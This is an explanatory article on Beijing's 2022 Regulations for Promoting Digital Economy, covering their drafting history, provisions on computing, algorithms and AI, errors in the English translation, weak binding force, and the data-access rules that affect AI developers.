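# Beijing's 2022 Digital Economy Promotion Regulations and their provisions on artificial intelligence

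## How Beijing came to pass the law, 2021 to November 2022

The *Regulations for Promoting Digital Economy in Beijing* (2022) are a municipal law of 58 articles on digital infrastructure, data, digital industries and the smart city. The Standing Committee of Beijing Municipal People's Congress, the smaller permanent body of the city's legislature, adopted them on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 1 January 2023. They require the city government to build computing capacity, open up public data and support a list of industries that includes artificial intelligence. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the economy bureau) leads this work.

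### Rank and type

The legislature's database page labels the Chinese original, 北京市人大常委会's *北京市数字经济促进条例* (2022), a "local regulation" (地方性法规), which is a law passed by a local people's congress or its standing committee. It ranks below national laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, but it is a law, unlike the plans and "measures" through which Chinese city governments set much of their policy.

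The legal scholar Song Baozhen, 宋 (2025), points out in *央地互动视角下我国数字经济立法之优化* (an article on central and local law-making for the digital economy) that under China's Legislation Law, a local regulation must not conflict with national law but does not have to implement a particular national law. Beijing could therefore legislate even though China had no national digital economy statute.

Some subjects do belong to the national legislature alone, including the basic institutions of civil law. Shenzhen ran into this limit when it drafted its data law. The consultation draft created rights in personal data and in public data, and Song reports that the city had to delete both. Beijing's officials were aware of the same problem. In June 2022, when they answered comments on a separate plan for opening up the digital economy, they refused a law firm's request to add work on who owns data. They wrote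 in the municipal government's table of replies, *《北京市数字经济全产业链开放发展行动方案》公开征集意见汇总情况*, that ownership was a matter for legislation, touched on national powers, and would be hard to settle soon.

The two national statutes that most constrain Beijing in this field are the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect that November. The Regulations cannot relax either. Articles 45 to 48 largely restate the kinds of duties those statutes already impose: nobody may process personal information unlawfully, public bodies must classify data and assess risks, and organisations must follow the security rules on sending important data abroad. A company in Beijing may use personal data only as the national statutes allow, whatever the Regulations encourage.

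The Regulations are also a promotion law (促进型立法), which mainly directs government to support an activity and imposes few prohibitions or penalties. Chinese lawyers contrast this with regulatory law (管理型立法), which constrains conduct and sets consequences for breaches. Promotion laws are usually recognizable by their vocabulary. In Guangzhou's digital economy law, Song counted 37 uses of "encourage", 59 of "support" and 24 references to unspecified "relevant departments".

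Beijing's text is of the same type. It has no chapter on legal liability and sets no fines. Article 57 allows leniency or exemption for mistakes that departments make while trying new ways to promote the digital economy. Some provisions are stricter. Article 49 bars platform companies from using data or algorithms to shut out other platforms, though the penalties have to come from competition law. Under Article 43, an information technology project that skips the required review is denied approval or funding, but this applies to projects the government pays for.

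Song argues that authorities can ignore many clauses in promotion laws without breaking them, or act on them only when their budgets allow. This is a fair criticism of much of what Beijing passed, but it leaves out that a promotion law can quite firmly establish who is responsible for the promotion.

### A planning target and a draft, 2021

The law grew out of Beijing's ambition to become a "global benchmark city" for the digital economy (全球数字经济标杆城市), which Article 1 lists among the law's purposes. The city's congress approved that aim in early 2021 as part of its five-year plan, as 邢 and 张 (2021) reported for a Xinhua information service in *北京两会绘制“十四五”数字经济发展蓝图*.

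By mid-July 2021, the economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) had finished a draft law and the papers applying for project approval, and was sending them to the municipal justice bureau for review. It reported this on 15 July in *北京市十五届人大四次会议第0867号建议的答复意见* (a reply to proposal no. 0867), a letter to Wang Huamin, a deputy in the city's congress who had asked for a digital economy law among other things. The bureau added that the law was on the Standing Committee's 2021 legislative plan.

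Project approval is an early step in making a local regulation. Under the city's rules for the process, 北京市人民代表大会's *北京市制定地方性法规条例* (2023), the applicant has to show that a law is necessary, feasible and lawful, and to name the problems it would solve and its core clauses. The Standing Committee's leading group of chairpersons then approves, refuses or postpones the project. The Standing Committee amended these rules eight months after it adopted the Regulations, so details may have differed in 2021. The finished draft was therefore not yet a bill in July 2021, and the bureau listed both project approval and deliberation among the remaining steps.

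The general offices of the city's Party committee and government jointly issued the benchmark city plan on 30 July 2021 and told every district to write its own version, according to the Dongcheng District government's background note, *关于《东城区推进数字经济标杆城市建设行动方案（2022-2024年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. The plan came two weeks after the letter, so it did not set the law in motion. The overlap between the two is unsurprising, because the economy bureau was organising the work on the plan while it drafted the law.

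In the English translation that Beijing Municipality (2024) published, the plan has three stages:

- by 2022, better infrastructure and a firmer position as the national benchmark;
- by 2025, a digital economy worth about 50 percent of the city's output;
- by 2030, a leading part in writing international rules, and the status of global benchmark city.

Beijing missed its target of having the digital economy make up 50 percent of the city's output. The share was 46.4 percent in 2025, according to Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *2030年北京建成全球数字经济标杆城市* (2026), and the city now expects to pass 50 percent by 2030.

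The plan, which dates from mid-2021, also set specific goals for AI. It called for Chinese AI chips and deep learning frameworks, and for very large models with trillions of parameters, including Chinese-language and multimodal models.

### Comment, readings and adoption, 2022

Almost ten months passed between the letter and the public draft, and no published document gives a reason. National law and policy changed in that period. The Personal Information Protection Law passed in August 2021, and the State Council issued a national digital economy plan in January 2022. Either could have led the drafters to revise their text. The local law was still planned in April 2022, when 北京市经济和信息化局's *关于《北京市数字经济全产业链开放行动方案》编制情况的说明* described the bureau's separate plan for opening up the digital economy as a complement to it.

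The bureau published the draft on 7 May 2022 and took comments until 6 June. The text adopted in November differs in at least two ways from the draft as summarised at the time by the legal information service DataGuidance in *Beijing* (2022). The draft provided for an international big data exchange, while the adopted Article 22 covers lawfully established data trading institutions in general and names none. The draft defined the digital economy as a series of economic activities that use data as a key factor of production, while the adopted text defines it as a "new economic form" that brings fairness and efficiency closer together.

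Beijing's new definition matches, character for character, the one in the digital economy law that Jiangsu province passed on 31 May 2022, 江苏省人大常委会's *江苏省数字经济促进条例* (2022). Both probably took it from the State Council's January plan. Borrowing of this kind was normal. Trivium China's *Adapting the digital economy to local conditions* (2022), a newsletter item from the week after the draft came out, noted that Beijing and Guangzhou shared key definitions and core sections. Song counted over 30 laws on big data or the digital economy passed by more than 20 provinces and cities between 2020 and 2022, and found them much alike in structure and content. Song attributes this partly to caution, because a local legislature that copies its neighbours runs less risk of conflict with national law.

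The bill then went to the Standing Committee, and this stage is the hardest to follow. The city's law-making rules normally require three readings, but two are enough if opinions largely agree, and one if the bill is simple or urgent. The sponsor explains the draft at the first reading, and committees of the congress then revise it and report on important disagreements. After adoption, the Standing Committee is supposed to publish the explanation and the report on the deliberations in its gazette, on its website and in Beijing Daily. Searches found neither document for the Regulations, so it is unclear how many readings the bill had, who objected to what, and when the exchange and the old definition were removed from the draft.

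The remaining evidence is limited and comes from outside the drafting process. On 28 July 2022, Chen Zhu, a vice-chairman of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, led a delegation of national legislators to study Beijing's digital economy. Li Wei, chair of Beijing's Standing Committee, briefed them on the city's legislative work. According to the National People's Congress' *Senior legislator leads survey on digital economy in Beijing* (2022), Chen urged Beijing to speed up its International Big Data Exchange, so the exchange's omission from the final text is no sign that the authorities had lost interest in it. After the regulations were adopted, the Beijing Municipal Government published *An Interpretative Guide to 'Regulations for Promoting Digital Economy in Beijing'* (2022), which summarises the provisions but does not describe how they changed.

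The Standing Committee adopted the law at its 45th meeting, on 25 November 2022. The full congress did not vote on it, although Article 3 calls the digital economy an important strategy for Beijing. Under the law-making rules, only matters of special importance to the city must go to the full congress. Wang Lei, a deputy head of the economy bureau, presented the law to the press that day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing to enact regulations to beef up digital economy* (2022), Wang stressed infrastructure, basic research and the digital upgrading of industry, and named AI as one of several core sectors, along with high-end chips, industrial software, big data and cloud computing. The digital economy had produced 1.28 trillion yuan in the first three quarters of the year, about 42.7 percent of the city's output.

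### The economy bureau's mandate

The economy bureau, one of whose deputy heads introduced the law, had also drafted it, and the law gave the bureau the central role. Under Article 5 it organises, coordinates and guides the promotion of the digital economy across the city. It drafts the plans, oversees how the supporting measures are carried out and moves the major projects forward, while its district counterparts do the same locally. Under Article 6 it works with the market regulator to develop local standards for key technologies, for data governance and compliance, and for the management of public data. Under Article 7 the statistics bureau measures the digital economy and publishes the results. The economy bureau helps to refine the method, and so has some influence on the figures that show how well its own work is going.

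Article 5 names 21 other departments, each of which promotes the digital economy within its own field. The most relevant to AI are the departments for science and technology, development and reform, health, public security and market regulation, and the cyberspace administration, which oversees the internet. The rest range from education and finance to sport and broadcasting.

The bureau coordinates these departments, which hold the same rank, but has no authority to give them orders. Under Article 4, major problems go up to the city and district governments. Beijing gave the coordinating job to this bureau, which looks after industry and information technology, but it could have chosen another department. Jiangsu gave the equivalent job to its development and reform department, the local planning agency.

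### Two cities that wrote AI laws instead

Shenzhen and Shanghai went further on AI in the same year, passing China's first local laws specifically on the AI industry. Like Beijing's, these were promotion laws, but their core was regulation based on risk. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the news weekly Outlook (瞭望) on the wave of local AI laws that other places began drafting in 2026, describes the rules. High-risk uses of AI need an assessment in advance, backed by risk warnings. Medium-risk and low-risk uses need only disclosure in advance and control afterwards. Shenzhen also legally required its government to publish lists of places where companies can use AI.

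The Regulations have no similar grading of risk. They identify the technologies Beijing wants to support, but contain almost nothing about which uses of AI need checking before they reach the public.

Why Beijing chose a general digital economy law over one specific to AI is not on record. A lack of legal power is a poor explanation. Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, has wider law-making powers than most cities, but Shanghai also wrote risk rules into an AI law. Beijing could also have passed both kinds of law, as Shenzhen did. The Standing Committee of Shenzhen's People's Congress adopted the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (2022) on 30 August. The simplest guess is that Beijing went ahead with the digital economy law because it had been on the legislative plan since 2021, with its title and lead department settled.

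OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the vote in Beijing. None of the three cities had written its law with such a product in mind. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook that large models had not yet attracted public attention in 2022 and that the laws of that year were meant to help establish the industry. That is surely right about the general public, but Beijing's officials had less reason to be surprised, because they had called for models with trillions of parameters in July 2021. Even so, the regulations' 58 articles do not mention large models.

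## What the law says about computing, algorithms and AI

The Regulations mention artificial intelligence five times, in Articles 13, 23, 27 (twice) and 35, and algorithms four times, in Articles 12, 13, 25 and 49. They do not define AI or set any rule on generative models. The lack of a definition does little harm because most of these articles promise support, and the departments that provide it can decide for themselves what counts as AI.

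The Chinese text is the law, and its meaning often depends on single words. The Standing Committee's English translation is fine as an overview, but it contains errors in several of the articles on AI, and some of them change who owes a duty or who is protected.

### Computing capacity and shared platforms

Article 9 requires the city and district governments to speed up construction of three kinds of digital infrastructure: information networks, computing infrastructure and "new technology infrastructure". Computing infrastructure means data centres, computing clusters and the systems that allocate their capacity. The governments must include digital infrastructure in their development and land-use plans, and other departments must help secure energy and land for it.

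Under Article 12, Beijing is to build clusters for AI computing (智能计算集群) and, with neighbouring cities, the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub of a national computing network. The hub is one of eight in the State Council's *“十四五”数字经济发展规划* (2022), the national digital economy plan for 2021 to 2025. Beijing is also to coordinate computing capacity and schedule it automatically (智能调度), which roughly means using software to send each job to machines that have room. The translation has "intelligent deployment", which conveys building capacity but not sharing it out. Article 12 sets no capacity target or deadline and names no responsible department.

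The same article says the city "supports" capping the total volume of new data centres (总量控制) and upgrading existing ones. "Supports" is an odd verb for a restriction. Article 12 does not set a ceiling or say who does, so an official would need another rule to refuse a data centre. It also does not explain how the cap fits with the instruction to build AI clusters. The two are compatible if Beijing reserves its capacity for AI computing and leaves other data centres to other regions, but that is an inference.

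Article 13 covers new technology infrastructure, including AI, blockchain, big data and privacy computing (methods for analysing data without exposing it). It supports shared platforms for "general algorithms" (通用算法), underlying technologies, and open-source software and hardware. The wording would allow a platform for large models but does not suggest one.

Its second paragraph is firmer and says that operators of new technology facilities funded mostly by public money must open them to outside users, as long as this is safe and orderly. The translation's phrase "primarily funded through financial resources" is too broad, because the Chinese term, 财政资金, means money from government budgets.

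This duty could be very useful to a start-up that cannot afford its own machines, but it may not cover publicly funded AI computing centres. Article 9 lists computing infrastructure and new technology infrastructure separately, and the duty to open up applies only to the latter. An AI computing centre could plausibly count as either. Article 13 also sets no rules on what the operator may charge or who gets priority when there is a queue.

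Article 14 allows private investment in building this infrastructure. The city may invest directly, work with companies or grant concessions, unless national law provides otherwise. "Eligible" companies and investors have the right to take part on equal terms, but the article does not define eligibility.

### AI as an industry and a product

Article 23 lists eight core industries for Beijing to cultivate, and AI comes fifth, after high-end chips, new displays, basic software and industrial software. City and district governments must support basic research and work on key technologies in these fields. Article 24 adds support for open-source communities, platforms and projects.

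Article 25 sounds the most like AI safety. It supports the development and use of "algorithm security" technology and products, and encourages a data security services industry that covers assessment, testing and certification, monitoring, and emergency response. But it treats security as something for companies to sell, and no company has to buy an assessment of its algorithms or let anyone else carry one out.

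Article 27 names the uses of AI that Beijing most wanted to see. It supports trials of self-driving vehicles in every kind of setting (全场景), which Beijing has since covered in a separate law, and promotes smart buses and delivery robots. It also favours research that uses big data and AI to produce knowledge across disciplines. A clause on medicine requires the city to find new ways of supervising AI-based treatments and medical devices. It is the only provision in the Regulations that mentions AI by name in connection with supervision. The clause does not specify which department should act, or whether the new supervision should be stricter or lighter. Lighter or faster supervision seems more likely, since the rest of the paragraph encourages online consultations and robotic surgery.

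Article 35 requires the agriculture department, working with others, to promote the "deep application" of AI and several other technologies in agriculture and the countryside. No other article requires a named department to spread the use of AI in a particular industry. The translation makes the duty less clear by replacing its second half with "efforts will be made".

Beijing Municipal Government's guide to the Regulations leaves almost all of this out. It mentions AI once, as a type of infrastructure.

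### Test sites, money and mistakes

Article 42 covers application scenarios (应用场景), which are real settings, such as hospitals or road networks, that their owners open for testing new products. Public bodies must open scenarios and provide conditions for tests and pilots, and the city's science and technology department must publish lists of them "regularly". Shenzhen's AI law has a similar duty, but Beijing's lists cover new technology in general.

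The translation makes Article 42 contradict itself, because "public institutions" have a duty in the first paragraph and are only encouraged in the second. The Chinese text uses two different terms. The duty falls on 公共机构, which Article 16 defines as state bodies and organisations with legal authority to manage public affairs. The encouragement applies to state-owned companies and 事业单位, the public service organisations that include most public hospitals and universities. A public hospital is therefore usually free to refuse to test a company's diagnostic software.

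Article 52 requires the departments responsible for finance, development and reform, science and technology, and the economy and information technology to increase funding for key technologies, major platforms and demonstration projects. It specifies no amount and creates no new fund. Zhejiang province's *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), an earlier law of the same kind, was more specific and required the provincial government to set up an investment fund for the digital economy.

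The second half of Article 52 may matter more to a young AI company. Public buyers normally have to hold an open tender for large purchases, and a firm selling the first version of its software has no track record. The article lets buyers use other methods to purchase first-of-a-kind equipment, first batches of a product and first versions of software, but only with legal approval.

Article 57 offers leniency to officials whose experiments go wrong if they meet "prescribed conditions". In the Chinese text, this sentence directly follows one about governments and their departments, but the translation extends the leniency to "individuals and entities", which might lead a company to think that it qualifies.

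The legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) makes the general case for such clauses in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a paper on "inclusive and prudent" regulation. Under this approach, officials give new kinds of business time to develop, and they intervene in proportion to the public risk. Liu argues that tolerance for error encourages both companies and governments to experiment, but also calls for stronger oversight because flexible regulation is unpredictable. Beijing's article provides for little such oversight. It refers to conditions for leniency without stating any, whereas Zhejiang lists five, including that the officials followed lawful procedures, sought no private gain and acted to limit the damage.

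### How much of this binds anyone

The verbs sort the AI provisions quite cleanly, although some articles fall into more than one group.

| Wording | Provisions |
|---|---|
| "Support" or "encourage" (支持, 鼓励) | Data-centre cap (12); algorithm platforms (13); open source (24); algorithm security products (25); self-driving trials and online medicine (27); scenarios in state-owned companies and public service organisations (42) |
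| "Shall" (应当) | AI computing clusters and scheduling (12); opening publicly funded facilities (13); core industries (23); farming (35); scenarios in public bodies and the published lists (42); funding (52) |
| "May" or "have the right to" (可以, 有权) | Private investment (14); purchases without open tender (52); leniency for officials (57) |
| "Shall not" (不得) | Conduct of platform companies (49) |

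The duties introduced by "shall" are weaker than they look. It would be hard for an outsider to prove a breach of a duty to "support" research or to coordinate funds. Only two of the duties in the table are specific enough to check. An outsider can see whether a publicly funded facility takes outside users and whether the science and technology department publishes its lists, although "regularly" could mean every month or every three years.

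The words "shall not" appear in only four of the regulations' 58 articles. Article 10 applies them to telecoms operators, Article 43 to contractors who handle public data, and Article 45 to data processing in general. Article 49 is the only one of the four that mentions algorithms.

The regulations prohibit platform companies from using advantages in data, algorithms, traffic, market position or capital to stop other platforms and apps from operating independently. Platform companies also may not harm the lawful interests of small and medium-sized companies. Nor may they unfairly limit consumers' choices or unfairly treat some consumers differently from others, for instance by charging a regular customer more than a new one for the same ride.

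In the Chinese text, the reference to algorithms belongs only to the first ban, so the ban on treating consumers unfairly applies whatever means the platform uses. The English translation merges the three bans, which wrongly implies that a consumer must show that the platform exploited one of the listed advantages. The Chinese text also requires regulators to protect 平台从业人员, the people who work through platforms, such as drivers and couriers, from the platform companies. The translation calls them "platform operators", which an English reader would take to mean the companies.

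### Where a penalty would come from

Beijing chose not to include a chapter on legal liability, although a promotion law can have one. Zhejiang's has three articles on liability. Developers there who fail to provide space for telecoms equipment in new buildings, and then ignore an order to correct this, face fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. Officials who falsify the main digital economy statistics, or fail to share public data as required, face correction orders and, in serious cases, disciplinary action.

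Jiangsu's law has no liability chapter, but under Article 84, breaches of the laws on network security, data security and personal information lead to administrative penalties, with civil or criminal liability where it applies. Officials who neglect their duties under the law face discipline. Beijing's regulations have no general clause of this kind. Article 49 requires regulators to deal with monopolies and unfair competition "according to law", a phrase that refers to national statutes.

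The Anti-Monopoly Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law are the relevant statutes when a platform shuts out a rival. The Personal Information Protection Law applies more directly to a platform that sets unfair prices by profiling its customers, because it forbids unreasonable price differences that result from automated decisions about individuals.

Abuse of a dominant market position, the central offence for a single powerful company, requires the company to be dominant, while Article 49 has no such requirement. A platform that is not dominant could therefore break Beijing's ban without committing that offence, and it would face no penalty unless its conduct also counted as unfair competition or broke some other statute. Article 49 also applies only to "platform companies", another undefined term, which may not include a firm that supplies an AI model to other businesses.

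### Copied wording

Critics of these laws object to the copying between them as well as to the weak duties they impose. The copying is easiest to check in the definition that Beijing shares with Jiangsu. The same words form the first sentence of the national plan, and Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, used them in a draft law that it released for comment in January 2026.

An undated consultation draft of Jiangsu's law called the digital economy "a series of economic activities", as did Guangdong's *广东省数字经济促进条例* (2021). Jiangsu switched to the plan's wording before adoption, as Beijing did. The plan is almost certainly the common source for all three places.

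It may not be the original source, though, because Zhejiang's law of December 2020 already had most of the sentence, including modern information networks as the main carrier and the "digital transformation of all factors" as a driving force. Only the ending is clearly different. In Zhejiang's version, the digital economy raises efficiency and improves the structure of the economy, while in the national version it brings fairness and efficiency closer together. Either the State Council's drafters borrowed from Zhejiang, or both used some earlier text.

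The borrowing goes well beyond the definition. Article 12's phrases on edge computing and scheduling are close to the plan's. Article 23 repeats all but one word of the plan's list of things China needs to supply for itself, from basic software to production equipment. Article 24 follows the plan on open source but drops the condition that supported projects have "independent core technology". The procurement clause in Article 52 is word for word from Zhejiang's law. Beijing's drafters probably also adapted Article 13, on new technology infrastructure, from Zhejiang's very similarly worded requirement that owners of publicly funded scientific instruments share them.

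The AI provisions with no counterpart in the plan include the cap on data centres, the self-driving trials, the supervision of medical AI and the published lists of scenarios. Beijing may have taken these from other policies, but they are at least choices about what the city needed. Apart from the lists, however, they are among the least binding provisions in the Regulations.

### Whether such laws are worth having

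In *我国数字经济立法的定位厘清、模式选择与体系构建*, an article on how China should legislate for the digital economy, Fu Jing (2026), a legal scholar at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, criticises the system as fragmented, with local laws of doubtful legitimacy and barriers between regions. Fu blames an unclear division of work between the centre and the provinces, and a poor understanding of how complex the digital economy is. In *类型化视野下的地方立法能力及其现代化路径*, Zhang Qiong (2023) had already found that local laws in general were much alike, and took this as a sign that cities are bad at reflecting local conditions. However, Zhang's finding concerns ordinary cities, and Beijing ranks with the provinces.

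Song gives the fullest defence of these local laws. Song concedes that provinces copy, and cites Liu Fengjing's complaint that promotion laws contain too much soft law and rely too heavily on incentives, but argues that a local law can acquire "practical authority" (实践性权威). A legislature has formal authority because of its rank, and it can earn practical authority by making rules that solve local problems. National lawmakers cannot predict how a fast-moving sector will develop. If a province tries a rule first, failure does less harm, and the central government can adopt what works.

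Song offers three examples: Liaoning's clause on data standards, Shenzhen's requirement that data trading platforms provide a safe and traceable market, and Shanghai's rules on platforms' liability for personal information. According to Song, the Shenzhen clause helped to improve the national rules on platform responsibility, though the article does not explain how. All three examples come from data laws rather than digital economy promotion laws, and none is from Beijing. This fits Song's complaint that the central government learns little from promotion laws because they contain so few testable rules.

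Song also discusses turning policy into law (政策法律化). Using a distinction from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Song describes three forms a policy can take in a statute. It can remain a statement of policy, now with the stability and authority of law, become a principle, such as fair competition, or become a full rule with a condition, a required conduct and a consequence. Song considers the full rule the final stage.

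Most of Beijing's AI articles are statements of policy. The duty to open publicly funded facilities and the bans that apply to platforms go further by prescribing conduct, but they specify no consequence for violations. Article 43, which sets a condition on funding for government IT projects, comes closest to a full rule, but it is not specific to AI.

Even a statement of policy has some use. The national plan ran only to 2025, but Beijing's articles have no end date, so a department seeking money for a computing cluster in 2027 can still cite Article 12. Copying is also a less serious fault than having no legal effect. The procurement clause was copied from Zhejiang, but it gives Beijing's public buyers an option they can use. The clause on medical AI appears nowhere in the national plan, and it obliges nobody to do anything.

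Better rules may have to come from national legislation. Fu reports that a national Digital Economy Promotion Law is on the legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, and argues that it should combine promotion with regulation while leaving room for local experiments. Wang Wenhua, whom Song cites, has written about what the law's chapter on legal liability should contain.

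## The data rules and their use for AI, 2023 to 2026

For many AI developers, the Regulations' articles on data matter more than the ones that mention AI. Much of a chatbot's training data can come from public web pages, but a model that analyzes X-rays or predicts traffic needs records held by hospitals and transport authorities. Its developer has to find those records, get lawful access to them and be able to prove later where they came from. Articles 15 to 22 describe how data should reach such users, and Articles 43 and 45 to 48 impose duties on the people who handle it.

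### How data reaches a user

Article 16 of the Regulations requires every public institution to list its data in a common catalogue, following standards that the economy bureau writes with other departments, and to send the data to a municipal platform. Each institution is responsible for keeping its data lawful, accurate, complete and up to date. The Beijing Big Data Center then cleans the data, shares it between departments and opens some of it to the public (Article 17). The centre also brings in data from outside government, partly by buying it, and maintains the city's basic databases on people, organisations, credit and geography.

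Outsiders may never see the catalogue, because Article 16 does not require anyone to publish it. They do see the annual lists or plans of data to be opened, which Article 18 requires. Some of this data is open to everyone and some only on conditions. The duty is easy to check but also easy to satisfy, since the article sets no minimum. The city's open data platform had 1.4 billion records in 2025, according to Beijing's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划* (2026). The target for 2030 is 1.7 billion, about a fifth more. The count is a poor guide to the data's value for training AI, since one record may be a single row in a table.

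More sensitive data can go into a public data zone (公共数据专区), a managed collection of data for one field with conditions on access. Article 19 provides for zones in fields including finance, health care, transport and spatial data. The city government may place a zone under "authorised operation", in which a chosen operator processes the data and supplies products made from it. Under the same article, the economy bureau is to promote innovation bases and laboratories where eligible organisations and individuals can work with specific data in a secure setting.

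Article 19 also lets the government try out special areas (特定区域) with new kinds of supervision. The Standing Committee's English translation calls these "designated public data zones", so they are easy to confuse with the zones for finance or health care. The Beijing Data Infrastructure Pilot Zone seems to be one of these special areas. The 68-square-kilometre district has 18 industrial parks and opened on 10 November 2023 to test ten policy measures, according to China Daily's *Beijing builds data infrastructure pilot zone* (2023).

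Under Article 20, companies and individuals may store, use, process, pass on and publish data they have lawfully and properly collected themselves, and the law protects their interests in the resulting "data products and data services", unless national law or a contract provides otherwise. The article does not mention ownership, which Beijing's officials had seen as touching on national powers. A city guide on data as intellectual property, *北京市企业数据知识产权工作指引（试行）* (2023), uses similarly cautious wording, referring to the interests of data "holders" and "processors". A cleaned and labelled dataset is clearly a data product, but the Regulations do not settle whether a model trained on it is one too.

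Article 21 supports registering and valuing data as an asset, and raising money against it. By the end of 2025, 27 listed companies in Beijing had data assets on their balance sheets, more than anywhere else in China, according to *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (王 and 田, 2026), a rating agency's review of the city's pilot. The Ministry of Finance's 2023 accounting rules for data probably contributed more to this than Article 21 did.

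Under Article 22, a data exchange must check where a seller's data came from and who both parties are, record the checks and the trades, and watch for abnormal trades. Public institutions are to trade their data products through exchanges, while private companies may trade elsewhere. The exchange's records could help a developer show where its training data came from. However, the article does not specify how thorough the check must be, or protect a buyer who relied on the check if the data turns out to be unlawful.

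### What data handlers must do

A software company that builds a system for a government department may see a lot of public data. Under Article 43, it must hand over the source code and data as the law and its contract require, and it may not keep, use, leak or pass on public data without permission. It therefore cannot train its own model on that data without permission. A department could give permission, but the article contains no criteria for when it should.

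Article 45 requires everyone who processes data to respect the law, public morals and "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理), a term the Regulations do not define. Article 46 makes the head of each organisation primarily responsible for its data security. Article 47 puts the cyberspace administration in charge of protecting critical information systems, together with the police and other departments.

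The most demanding duties are in Article 48. Organisations must have a system for data governance and compliance, and must assess whether their methods of anonymising or de-identifying data are secure for the use in question. The use matters because removing the name from a head scan may be enough on a closed hospital system, but a company with photographs of the patient might recognise the face. Organisations must also repair security flaws at once and, after an incident, act immediately, inform users and report to the authorities.

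Because the Regulations have no liability chapter, penalties for breaking these rules must come from national statutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China has also issued national rules on risk assessment, the *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), jointly with the ministries for industry and public security.

### A company that wants hospital scans

A company might want chest scans from Beijing's public hospitals to train a model that finds lung tumours. It can use whatever is on the open data platform, but patients' scans are unlikely to be there. To get scans that aren't on the platform, it has to know whether they count as public data. Only data from public institutions counts, and most public hospitals probably fall outside that group, as they do under Article 42. A hospital outside the group has no duty to list its scans in the catalogue, and Article 18 only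 encourages it to share them.

The company can therefore ask the hospital directly. Article 20 allows the hospital to provide data it collected lawfully, and the two can negotiate terms, but the hospital can refuse.

The other main route is a public data zone for health care. *北京市公共数据专区授权运营管理办法（征求意见稿）* (2023), the economy bureau's July draft of the rules, describes the procedure, though the final version of December 2023 may differ. The company would deal with the zone's operator as one of the operator's "partners" (合作方). The city government approves the operator, normally for five years. The operator must have a Communist Party organisation that decides on matters of authorised operation. When the operator requests the scans for a particular use, the department supervising the zone assesses the request, and the body that supplies the data must also agree.

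Under the draft, raw data stays inside the zone and users compute on it without seeing it (数据可用不可见), so the company would not get copies of the scans. The operator's platform must be able to train and test models, so the company would bring its model to the platform. Because models are among the products a zone may supply, the company could presumably take the trained model out. The operator would have to file each product's price and permitted uses with the supervising department. Public services might get such products free, but a commercial developer would probably have to pay.

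Neural networks can memorise parts of their training data, but the draft does not require anyone to test whether a trained model could reveal the scans. Article 48's duty to assess anonymisation might cover such testing, but only if it is read broadly.

The national Personal Information Protection Law applies to any scan that somebody could link to a patient. It treats health data as sensitive, so a company relying on consent needs the patient's separate consent for this use. The law doesn't cover anonymised data, but only if nobody can identify the patient or reverse the process. De-identified data, which somebody could still match to the patient with extra information, remains personal data. The national rules on authorised operation, *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）* (2025), also exclude data whose use would infringe personal privacy or trade secrets. If the company wants to sell its finished model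 for diagnosis, the software is a medical device and needs registration under national rules.

In March 2026 Beijing published a draft on authorised operation, *北京市公共数据资源授权运营管理办法（征求意见稿）* (2026), that would change the company's position considerably. It would count data from public service organisations and companies as public data if they produce it while performing legal duties or providing public services. This would include most hospital scans. The draft would also bar sector departments and their subordinate organisations from hiring outsiders to turn public data into products for sale, except through the authorised procedure. A hospital under the health department could find it hard to make a private deal over a commercial model.

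The draft adds one new way to obtain data. If people expressly agree to the use of their data, the responsible department must supply it. The city would collect this consent through channels such as its public services app, Jingtong (京通). The company could recruit patients instead of persuading hospitals, although it would need a great many patients.

### From the economy bureau to the data administration

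The city's first efforts under these articles were modest. Article 48 encourages organisations to appoint chief data officers, and Beijing held a training course for them in March 2023. Officials handed out the first certificates on 26 May. *Beijing strengthens efforts toward digital economy* (Cao, 2023) reported that Wang Lei of the economy bureau presented the training as a way to implement the Regulations.

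In June the city issued opinions on data as a "factor of production", a Chinese policy term that places data alongside land, labour and capital. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of the Implementation Opinions on Better Leveraging Data* (2023) summarises them. The opinions distinguish between interests in holding data, in processing and using it, and in operating products made from it, a more precise division than the one in Article 20. The Big Data Center was to register public data assets, and the Beijing International Data Exchange was to offer registration for other data. The opinions also called for new zones in health care and transport, modelled on the existing one for finance, and for "data training bases", which the summary does not explain.

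The zone rules came next and are clearly linked to the Regulations. Article 19 permits authorised operation, and the economy bureau's draft specifies who may apply and how, citing the Regulations among its legal bases. The Regulations did not create the zones. Beijing issued guidance on them in 2022, the year the Standing Committee adopted the Regulations, according to the city's drafting note to the 2026 rules.

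In January 2024 the city formed a government services and data administration (the data administration), which became the responsible agency. Its annual accounts, 北京市政务服务和数据管理局's *2025 年度部门决算（公开）*, say that its duties include all of the city's data work, the rules for the data market and the drafting of data laws. The data administration, which includes the Big Data Center, spent about 277 million yuan on "data affairs" in 2025. The centre's duties have barely changed, and 北京市大数据中心's *2026 年度单位预算信息公开* describes them in almost the same words as Article 17.

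The drafts leave little doubt that data duties passed from the economy bureau to the administration, although neither the administration's accounts nor the bureau's accounts for the same year, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2025 年度部门决算（公开）*, state this. In 2023 the economy bureau was to receive applications from would-be operators and supervise the general-purpose zones. In the 2026 draft the city's data department coordinates the system, and the economy bureau has no role. The bureau still handles industry and software and has kept a centre for promoting the digital economy. Articles 16, 18 and 19 of the 2022 Regulations still name the economy bureau, so a developer who relies on them would go to the wrong office first.

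The 2026 draft would also change the legal basis of the data rules. It would repeal the December 2023 rules, and its opening article cites three national statutes, the national rules of 2025 and the city's own opinions of May 2025, but not the Regulations. It is unclear whether the city has since adopted the draft, but the draft shows that Beijing can rebuild the system described in Article 19 without relying on that article.

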